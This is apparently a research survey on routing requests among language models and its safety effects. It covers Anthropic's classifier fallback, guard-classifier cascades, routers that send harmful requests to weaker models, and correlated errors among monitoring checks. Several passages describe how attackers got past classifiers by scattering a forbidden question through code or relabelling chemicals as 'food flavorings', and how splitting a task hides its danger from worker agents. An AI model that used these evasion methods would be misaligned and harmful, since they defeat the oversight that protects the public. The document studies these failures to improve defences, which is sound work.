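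Biology needs broad safeguards because helpful and harmful research can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Someone planning a biological weapon could describe similar work as medical research, and a classifier given only the request may be unable to distinguish the two. Anthropic therefore also considers who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards.

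Anthropic builds this kind of classifier in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should allow and what it should flag. In Anthropic's example from an earlier system, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.
2. They produce training examples that follow these rules.
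3. They train a classifier on the examples.
4. They test whether it still catches dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and whether it lets harmless ones through.

The boundary includes a safety margin, so the classifier deliberately flags some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

The fallback has since spread to other Claude models. The table shows what happens to flagged requests, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

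| Type of request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and molecular design | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Some work on developing advanced language models, such as code for certain specialised chips | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
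| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Each model's safeguards depend on its abilities. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to a novel biological threat, so Opus 5 can answer biology requests that Fable 5 routes to it. Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, so riskier cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has to reconsider this arrangement with every new model, because the successors of a fallback model may be capable enough to need a fallback themselves.

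In Claude's apps, switching is on by default. The software runs a flagged request again on the Opus model and tells the user. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, unlike in ChatGPT, where a safety switch is temporary. Returning to Fable may trigger another switch, because the flagged message is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a web page can cause a switch even if the user's message is harmless. If the user turns switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Companies that build products on Claude have to set up switching themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

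How well this design works depends on how much help a malicious user can still get from the weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic claims only that Opus cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable could. Opus also has its own safeguards, which may block the request.

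Anthropic's launch tests provide good evidence that the classifiers catch most misuse. The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. One outside tester found that Fable complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaking techniques. More than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak (a method that works on most harmful requests in a field). But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For the hacking tasks, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, the fallback model, so those results do not show how much help an attacker would get from Opus.

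### SCRouter: learning when to put security first

Fable's fallback follows fixed rules about which model answers each category of flagged request. SCRouter, the router in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, instead learns how each model handles ordinary and risky requests, then weighs the two according to the request. Like R2-Router, it chooses a token budget as well as a model:

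1. A small language model turns the request into an embedding, and a simple classifier called a probe uses the embedding to estimate *w*, the probability that the request is security-sensitive.
2. For each combination of model and budget, another component predicts *π*, the chance that the model finishes its answer within the budget, and how many tokens it will write.
3. SCRouter predicts two quality scores for each combination: utility, *U*, and security, *S*. Each is an average of the expected score for a finished answer and for one that the budget cuts off, weighted by *π*.
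4. It chooses the combination with the highest value of

(1 − *λ*) × [(1 − *w*) × *U* + *w* × *S*] − *λ* × *C*

Here *C* is the predicted cost on a scale where 1 is the largest nominal cost in the training data, and *λ* runs from 0 to 1, as in R2-Router. The router chooses models almost entirely by utility when *w* is close to 0 and almost entirely by security when *w* is close to 1.

Take two hypothetical models. A general model has a utility of 0.9, a security of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. A security-minded model has a utility of 0.5, a security of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1. With *λ* at 0.2, the totals are:

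| Request | *w* | General model | Security-minded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a tax rule | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Write a message that tricks someone into revealing a password | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The router picks the general model for the tax question and the security-minded model for the other request.

SCRouter needs separate scores for finished and unfinished answers because a token limit affects utility and security differently. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finishing an ordinary task, and scores 0.9 if it finishes and 0.05 if it doesn't. Its predicted utility is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31. But an unfinished answer to a harmful request is often still safe, and a refusal takes few words. In the tests, Qwen3-Coder-30B's utility rose from 40.5% with a budget of 120 tokens to 79.4% with about 4,000, but its security was highest at 120.

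To train and test the router, the researchers built SCRouterBench, a set of 38,869 requests. About half are ordinary questions in fields such as mathematics and science. The rest cover nine areas of security, including harmful requests, privacy, stereotypes and hidden instructions meant to take control of the model. Twelve models answered each of these requests, plus 2,753 from unfamiliar sources, under 12 budgets, which produced about 6 million scored answers.

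The results below show how much of the gap between random choice and the oracle each router closed, averaged over a range of costs. A score of 0 matches random choice, and 100 matches the oracle. RADAR is another router that chooses both a model and a budget, but rates each model on a single scale of ability.

| Router | All requests | Ordinary | Security | Unfamiliar sources: all | Unfamiliar sources: security |
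|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter, largest version | 60.9 | 52.9 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| SCRouter, smallest version | 59.9 | 53.9 | 66.6 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| R2-Router | 48.0 | 49.4 | 39.1 | 15.6 | 0.3 |
| RADAR | 39.2 | 44.9 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

Nearly all of SCRouter's advantage over R2-Router comes from security requests. Its largest version led R2-Router by 32.9 points on those and by only 3.5 on ordinary ones. Predicting utility and security separately can explain most of this gap. When the researchers used a single predictor instead, SCRouter's overall score fell to 49.9, barely above R2-Router's. Using the same *w* for every request lowered the score to 54.0. The number of options cannot explain the gap, since both routers choose from the same 144 combinations.

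Only 29% of this benchmark's "security" set consists of harmful requests, including those about cyberattacks. The rest includes fairness questions, where a model scores by correctly predicting people's incomes, and ethics questions, where it scores by correctly judging whether an action is wrong. SCRouter's 32.9-point lead on the whole set therefore does not mean that it is that much better at preventing dangerous answers.

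The results on unfamiliar sources are a better guide to real use, because people who want to misuse a model can write requests unlike any in the training data. SCRouter still did much better than the other routers on these sources, and a medium-sized version scored highest, at 50.2. But the probe detected only 74.2% of security requests from unfamiliar sources, compared with 99.6% from familiar ones. It may have learned partly to recognise the style of particular datasets. When the probe misses a risky request, the router gives most weight to utility and may pick a capable model that is easy to misuse.

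The experiments also used only single text messages and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best commercial models may differ less in security, or differ in other ways, so the benefit may not be the same size for them. SCRouter has no absolute limit on harm, so it is unsuitable as the only safeguard against the severe failures that Abbas and colleagues would cap. Its developers describe it as a way to manage costs, not as a guarantee of safety.

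### Making safety checks cheap

A larger guard classifier might catch more of the requests that a simple probe misses, but running one on every message is expensive. One solution is to route messages among the classifiers too, so that a small one handles easy cases and a large one handles hard ones.

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Guard. In one example, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and a model explains how to hide it in a closet or dumpster. The small guard classified the exchange as harmful, while the large one recognised that it was safe.

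The router learned from thousands of labeled exchanges. An exchange counted as hard only if the small guard was wrong and the large guard was right. If both were wrong, using the large guard would take more computation without fixing the mistake. The router itself adds little computation because it uses the hidden state that the small guard already produces.

A simpler method is to call the large guard whenever the small one is uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the large guard would do better. Lee and colleagues compared the methods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. Across six benchmarks, their router averaged 0.505 for identifying hard exchanges, while the uncertainty method averaged 0.346. The router sent 19.7% of exchanges to the large guard and about matched the accuracy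 of using that guard for everything, with an average F1 of 0.755 for detecting harm.

The router could still improve. On one benchmark, the small guard scored 0.670 and the large one 0.709, but an oracle that used the large guard only for hard exchanges, 5.27% of all exchanges, scored 0.815. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the router information from the large guard, which improved its choices but made the system slower than running the large guard alone.

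A router can get better at identifying hard exchanges while the system gets worse at detecting harm. A version of SafeRoute that used an earlier layer of the small guard scored 0.566 at identifying hard exchanges, better than the standard version. But it sent only 10.8% of exchanges to the large guard, and the F1 for detecting harm fell to 0.738. SafeRoute also judges each exchange in isolation, as Xue and colleagues say existing routers do, so it could miss a harmful plan spread over several messages.

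Anthropic has used staged checks on a commercial model. Its earlier system had one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's answer. Attackers got around these by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through a long block of code for Claude to reassemble, or by having Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together. This made attacks harder but cost 50% more.

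They then put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% to the large one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first check accounts for more than three-quarters of this, so the next step was to make that check use almost no compute.

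The final system first screens each exchange with a probe. As Claude writes, it computes internal numbers called activations, and the probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This takes only one multiplication and one addition per number, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run another language model. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the large classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. The probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, so the total is about 0.055 units of compute, roughly an eighth of what the two-classifier system uses.

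The table compares the four systems. An attack counted as successful if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Successful attacks found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
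| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers it developed. The system can keep its refusal rate low because an alarm from the probe only triggers a second check by the large classifier. Out of a million exchanges, the large classifier checks about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500, so more than 99% of the probe's alarms do not lead to a refusal.

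The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better security. Testers found one successful attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 on the two-classifier system. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

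A staged check can miss attacks that its large classifier would have caught, because that classifier only checks exchanges the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first of their two classifiers to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though most of what it flags in normal use is harmless.

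## The case that combining models adds new risks

Developers usually test a model's safety by giving it harmful requests and counting how often it complies. Critics of combined systems argue that models that do well on this test individually may still be unsafe when used together.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a simple version of the claim that combining models adds new risks. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send email but cannot read the records. Together they can leak the records, though neither could alone. Spera's general method starts with a list of abilities and a list of rules of the form "A and B together make C possible". It adds to the first list any ability the rules make possible, and repeats until there are no more to add. The proof needs only three abilities and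 one rule, an example Spera describes as deliberately minimal.

Such dependencies appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, meaning that at least one step needed more than one earlier ability at once. That figure doesn't show that any of the combinations were dangerous. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so the conclusion has commercial value. The proof suggests checking the combined list of abilities instead of each agent's list, but this requires someone to write down every relevant rule, which nobody can do fully for a language model.

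Combining models may also remove a weakness that kept one of them safe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the examples of a model that works only in a narrow field and one that lacks long-term memory and planning. A coordinator could supply the planning, and other models could cover the other fields. The paper presents this as a possibility and reports no known case of advanced AI agents acting together as a single dangerous agent.

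Moslem and Kelleher note that attackers can mislead routers with crafted inputs. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can do harm by combining models that were each judged safe on their own. A combined system can also become less safe without any attack.

### Workers that see only part of a task

A worker that receives the instruction "attach this file and press send" has little reason to refuse. It might need to be told that the file contains passwords and that the recipient is outside the company to recognize the problem. A coordinator can leave out these details simply by writing short, clear subtasks.

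Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, using 300 handwritten tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Each task begins with a harmless instruction, and the danger comes either from the agent's surroundings, such as a link to a fake login page, or from the result of following the instruction. In CoAct-1, the system they examined most closely, a coordinator assigns subtasks and a worker takes up to five steps on each.

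Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm more often in systems where a coordinator divides tasks among workers than it did alone, and Ding and colleagues attribute this to the splitting of tasks. When they joined the subtasks back together, the model still could not work out what the user had wanted. A monitor that reads only the coordinator's instructions might therefore miss the danger too. They also found that a model's safety training takes effect mainly in the first few steps of a task. A worker takes those steps after the coordinator has made the job look routine.

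Because the users in these tasks mean well, the experiment is better evidence that workers overlook dangerous situations than that they overlook malicious plans. Single agents also overlooked many of the dangers, so splitting the work worsened an existing weakness.

The obvious remedy is to give every worker the original request, as Yan recommends to improve accuracy. This conflicts with Fugu-Ultra's practice of isolating its workers from one another. An operator could give workers the user's request while hiding the other workers' reasoning, but then a worker would not learn of a danger that another had found.

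### Routers that judge difficulty instead of danger

A harmful request may be short and simple, so a router designed to save money may send it to a cheap model. If that model is less likely to refuse, the routing makes the system less safe.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested this in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, presented at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. Their benchmark, DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized"), has 3,087 requests covering programming, mathematics, translation, factual questions, general instructions, privacy and safety. Many are deliberately easy enough for a weak model to answer as well as a strong one, so a router that recognises difficulty should send them to the weak model. The safety part consists of 50 harmful requests.

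Kassem and colleagues tested three versions of RouteLLM, which learns from people's votes between pairs of answers. One version uses matrix factorisation, which represents each model and request as a list of numbers and combines these lists to predict which model would win the vote. Another uses BERT, a small language model, and the third uses the larger Llama 3 8B. In the safety test, these routers chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B. Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. One chose between a small and a large Llama 3 model, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

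The table shows the share of requests that each router sent to the stronger model.

| Router | Simple code | Simple arithmetic | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon, Llama models | 32% | 70% | 69.3% |
| Amazon, Claude models | 30% | 64% | 10% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% | 50% |

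The first two routers did close to the opposite of what an operator would want. They sent almost all the easy code and arithmetic to the expensive model and almost all the harmful requests to the weak one. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers had learned to recognise categories, such as "mathematics", and not difficulty. Amazon's Llama router was the only one that clearly favoured the stronger model for harmful requests. (Its 69.3% is not a possible share of 50 requests, so that figure must come from a different number of tests.)

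Mistral-7B complied with all the harmful requests, while GPT-4o refused all of them when they were plainly worded. A system that sends 4% of the plainly worded requests to GPT-4o and the rest to Mistral-7B would therefore comply with 96% of them.

The training data may explain the pattern. Of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data. People who ask for something harmful may vote for whichever model complies, which would train a router to favor the less careful model for such requests.

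The test is small and the models are old. Kassem and colleagues also measured compliance only for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, so they didn't show whether Claude 3 Haiku refused harmful requests as reliably as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it did, Amazon's Claude router did not reduce safety by sending Haiku 90% of those requests.

### How routing changes the rate of harmful answers

Suppose a strong model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a cheap one with 20%. If a router sends 70% of harmful requests to the cheap model, the system complies with

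0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1% = 14.3%.

The operator now adds a guard classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and diverts them to the strong model. The other 10% go through the router as before, so the system complies with

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 14.3% = 2.33%.

The guard removes most of the added risk, but the system still complies with harmful requests more than twice as often as the strong model alone. A better guard would narrow the gap but not reverse it, because even if it caught every harmful request, the strong model would still comply with 1% of them.

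Supporters of combined systems can reply that the result depends on what the guard does and which models are in the pool. A guard that blocks requests can bring the rate below 1%, and a router does no harm if every model in the pool is equally safe.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get an answer |
|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 1% |
| Router, no guard | 14.3% |
| Router, guard diverts 90% to the strong model | 2.33% |
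| Router, guard blocks 90% | 1.43% |
| Router, guard blocks 95% | 0.72% |
| Router, both models comply with 1%, no guard | 1% |
| Strong model alone, guard blocks 90% | 0.1% |

With the original pool, the guard has to block about 93% of harmful requests for the router to be as safe as the strong model without a guard. The last row is a fairer comparison, because an operator who has a guard can also use it with a single model. If both models are equally safe, the router with the same guard also reaches 0.1%.

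A guard that blocks flagged requests also refuses some harmless ones, which the table doesn't show. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and the guard wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Blocking would stop 900 harmful requests and refuse about 10,000 harmless ones. If the guard diverted flagged requests instead, the harmless ones would get slower and more expensive answers, but probably good ones. An operator may therefore prefer to divert most flagged requests and block only the most dangerous kinds.

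The calculations also assume that every harmful answer is equally bad. That assumption is wrong for requests about hacking, for example, where Claude's fallback relies on the weaker model's help being less harmful. But any model can write an abusive message, and the results are about equally harmful, so for those requests the 14.3% is a real loss of safety.

An operator could instead choose the safest model in advance and use it for everything. Bhatti and Vaddina found that this often gives the same result as routing by predicted harm. When they tested such a router on categories of harm absent from its training data, in at least 82% of cases it sent every request to the model an operator would have chosen as safest. However, the safest model may refuse too many harmless requests.

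### Checks that make the same mistakes

Operators often add a second check in case the first one fails. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful requests, and either can stop a request. If their mistakes are independent, 5% × 5% = 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. But if the second check catches only half of what the first one missed, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. Testing each check alone would not reveal the difference, because each misses 5% in both cases.

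*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety in general. Several layers of protection can greatly reduce risk, but they help much less if the conditions that defeat one layer also defeat the others.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects the two cases. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both miss is

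*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each has a miss rate of 5% and their joint miss rate is 2.5%, *ρ* is about 0.47.

Correlations of that size occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The checks should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 actions tested. Two language models used as judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in about six cases (1.1%), but this happened in 29 (5.2%). The second judge therefore caught only about half of what the first missed, as in the example.

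Combining a judge with a different kind of check worked much better. Yang paired one with 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text without using a language model. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge. But only seven actions, or 1.3%, got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected if the two checks were independent. By Yang's measure, the rules plus a judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1 independent checks, compared with about 1.2 to 1.6 for any two judges.

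Improving one check does not always improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses fell by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

These results may overstate how well the rules work, since their developers had tuned them on some of the test cases. On a separate set of actions, the rules missed 52.9%. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, and someone who knows a fixed rule can look for a way around it. Some of the overlap between judges may also come from cases that are hard for any judge. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of this overlap, depending on the method.

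Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

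9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Some of the answers counted as errors concern ambiguous sentences that people also disagree about, so the models' errors might overlap less where the right answer is clearer.

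Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answer, which makes it look as if they have confirmed each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between accurate models, and between models with shared characteristics. But a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

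One likely cause is that developers use similar materials and methods. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different sources may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. A safety check built on one model may therefore be less independent of another model than it appears.

Testing models in pairs can underestimate how often every model in a pool fails on the same task. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and a few of them may have had faulty reference answers. But no router or vote can recover a correct answer that no model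 gave. For safety, the equivalent would be a harmful request that every check in the system misses.

Using models from different families may help less than operators expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of the shared errors, so choosing a more accurate checker could help more than choosing one from a different family.

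That conclusion applies less to checks that are already accurate. If two checks each miss 5%, then according to the formula, the same drop in correlation would cut their joint misses by a quarter, from about 2.0% to 1.5%. At low error rates, correlation accounts for most joint misses.

Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of statements that cannot both be true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong statement.

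### Limits that apply to only one model

Governments and developers often limit individual models. The US export controls of June 2026 covered particular Anthropic models, and the classifiers on Claude Fable check requests to Fable. Neither limit covers a group of other models that can do the same work.

Sakana AI's launch announcement promotes Fugu-Ultra as standing "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview "without the risk of export controls", although neither model is in its pool. If a government restricts a model because of what it can do, similar abilities may therefore remain available through a combination of unrestricted models.

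Sakana AI claims that Fugu-Ultra matches the restricted models, based on benchmarks in programming, science and reasoning. These benchmarks don't establish that it matches them in the skills that most concern governments, such as breaking into secure networks or designing pathogens. The worker models also keep their own safeguards, and any of them may refuse a subtask. But a worker's provider may receive only one subtask, in which case its safeguards also lack the context of the whole task.

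In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that human-level general ability could first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. There would be no single model to test before release, and the network might reach that level gradually, without anyone noticing. It could also be hard to say who was responsible for any harm. They recommend tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and how quickly new combinations of agents gain abilities that no member has.

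Limits on individual models could still reduce what combinations can do, because a coordinator can only use available models. Fugu-Ultra's average score was about four points above that of its best worker, so a restricted model with a much larger lead would be hard to match by combining others. Developers and governments could also test the whole service, including its coordinator, workers and tools, and limit it as they would a single model with the same abilities.

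## Whether several models outperform the best single model at the same cost

Researchers who have compared both scores and costs find that the best routers give slightly better answers than the best single model for the same money. Dividing a task among several agents helps with a few kinds of work but often makes results worse. A combination of models can beat its best member simply by spending more, so scores published without a cost per task, such as Sakana AI's for Fugu-Ultra, don't show whether the combination is better at the same cost.

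### Routers compared with GPT-5

The largest of these router comparisons is LLMRouterBench, from January 2026. Li and colleagues recorded about 400,000 answers by 33 models to questions from 21 datasets, then used them to test ten routing methods. One pool consisted of the 20 small models mentioned earlier. The other had 13 larger models from eight providers, and GPT-5 was the best single model among them. For this second pool, they used ten datasets covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and using tools. They trained the routers that needed training on 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this with five different splits.

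The table shows the results for the larger models. The cost is the total for all the test questions.

| System | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 65.96 | $125.60 |
| Random choice | 53.45 | $52.17 |
| OpenRouter (nine datasets) | 49.67 | $82.31 |
| HybridLLM | 57.56 | $18.65 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.71 | $59.15 |
| RouteLLM | 67.67 | $111.26 |
| GraphRouter, highest-accuracy setting | 67.79 | $150.32 |
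| Avengers-Pro, a cheaper setting | 66.21 | $87.34 |
| Avengers-Pro, a high-accuracy setting | 68.58 | $123.62 |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.16 | $126.26 |
| Oracle | 85.66 | $23.04 |

Avengers-Pro scored 2.6 percentage points (4%) higher than GPT-5 and cost slightly less. At the cheapest setting that still matched GPT-5's score, it cost 31.7% less than GPT-5. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT saved more but scored six to eight points below GPT-5.

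OpenRouter's automatic router, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5 and did worse than random choice. It chose from its own fixed pool, which customers could not change and which included some much older models, so the comparison is weak evidence about its routing method. But the pool also included GPT-5, so the service would have done far better by using GPT-5 for everything.

Avengers-Pro's gain came from only three of the ten datasets. It beat GPT-5 by about 19 points on the software problems of SWE-bench, 9 on the factual questions of SimpleQA and 6 on the open-ended requests of ArenaHard. On each of the other seven it did slightly worse. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench was also oddly low. It solved only 16.67% of the problems, while even the cheapest model in Garg and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Verified solved 69.4%. Something in the benchmark's set-up probably lowered GPT-5's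 score. Without SWE-bench, Avengers-Pro's average lead would be only about 0.9 points.

Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 69.16, higher than any of the routers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an operator would have to know in advance which model will do best on each dataset. But Li and colleagues found similar results with the small models, and they conclude that much of what routers learn may be simple distinctions, such as mathematics versus programming.

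### How Avengers-Pro works

The router that did best is also one of the simplest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond GPT-5*, describe how it works:

1. The software converts each training question into an embedding and sorts the questions into 60 clusters of similar meaning.
2. It records every model's accuracy and total cost on each cluster.
3. Within each cluster, it rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1. The most accurate model gets an accuracy of 1, and the cheapest model gets a cost of 0. Each model's score is then *α* × accuracy + (1 − *α*) × (1 − cost), where *α* (alpha) sets how much accuracy matters.
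4. When a new request arrives, the software finds the four nearest clusters, adds up each model's scores on them and picks the model with the highest total.

Suppose three models answer the questions in one cluster with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50%, at costs of $10, $3 and $1. Their rescaled accuracies are 1, 0.75 and 0, and their rescaled costs are 1, 0.22 and 0. If *α* is 0.5, the scores are 0.50, 0.76 and 0.50, so the second model scores highest. If *α* is 0.9, the scores are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.10, so the most accurate model scores highest.

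The method requires no neural network training. To add a model, the operator only has to run it on the training questions. But rescaling hides how large the differences in accuracy are. If every model answers between 89% and 90% of a cluster's questions correctly, the rescaled accuracies still run from 0 to 1, and the router may choose a much more expensive model to gain one percentage point.

### Why routers remain far below the oracle

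With the larger models, Avengers-Pro closed only about 13% of the gap between GPT-5 and the oracle. With the small models, the original version, Avengers, scored 71.94 and closed about 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle.

Li and colleagues found that routers often fail when only a few models can answer a question. On 11.9% of the test questions, at most three of the 20 small models in the pool were right. Avengers got 24.6% of these questions right, and another leading router, EmbedLLM, got 23.2%. A router that relies on each model's average score on a cluster will tend to miss such cases, because a model that is usually the worst choice for the cluster may be the only one that can answer a particular question.

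Better embeddings did not help much. When Li and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 22.7 million parameters, Avengers' score fell by less than a point. Adding more models brought diminishing returns, even for the oracle. A small pool of the strongest models did better than a random pool of the same size.

Some of the gap between the oracle and the best single model is probably luck, which no router could predict. GPQA questions have four options, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75²⁰ = 99.7% of the time. The oracle scored 97% on GPQA, and the best small model scored 59%. On AIME, a mathematics competition where guessing rarely works, the oracle scored 88% and the best model 79%. The oracle's score is therefore a poor guide to how much better routers could become, especially on multiple-choice tests.

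### RouterArena's ranking

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, compared 12 routers on 8,400 questions. They chose questions from 44 categories based on the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to classify books, and measured difficulty by how many of 42 models got each question right. Their main score is

*S* = 1.1 × *A* × *C* / (0.1 × *A* + *C*),

where *A* is accuracy and *C* measures cheapness on a scale from 0 to 1. Each doubling of the cost lowers *C* by the same amount, about 0.065. The score puts most of the weight on accuracy. A router that answers 70% of questions correctly for $1 per thousand ties with one that answers 71.5% correctly for $2.

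MIRT-BERT, a router that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, came first in the paper's 2025 ranking by this score. Microsoft's Azure router was second, followed by two open-source routers, CARROT and vLLM Semantic Router. GPT-5 with its built-in router came fifth. It was the most accurate at every level of difficulty but cost much more than most of the others.

Lu and colleagues also compared each router with the best model in its own pool. Most had nearly the same accuracy and cost as that model, which suggests they relied on it too much. CARROT and vLLM Semantic Router did better, saving about 35% while losing less than 2% of the accuracy. NIRT-BERT only matched its best model's accuracy, at 378% of the cost. A typo or a paraphrase often led many of the routers to choose a different model.

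Both of these benchmarks mainly test a router's choice for one request at a time. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests the choices a router makes during long agent tasks. One part gives the router 970 partial task records, taken from 520 tasks, and checks whether it picks the cheapest class of model that can do the next step without making the task fail. In the other part, the router chooses a model for every call while an agent works on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark measures the number of problems solved and the actual cost. Garg and colleagues' router, tested on the same 500 problems, had almost no advantage over GPT-5.3 Codex alone.

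### Why developers report larger savings

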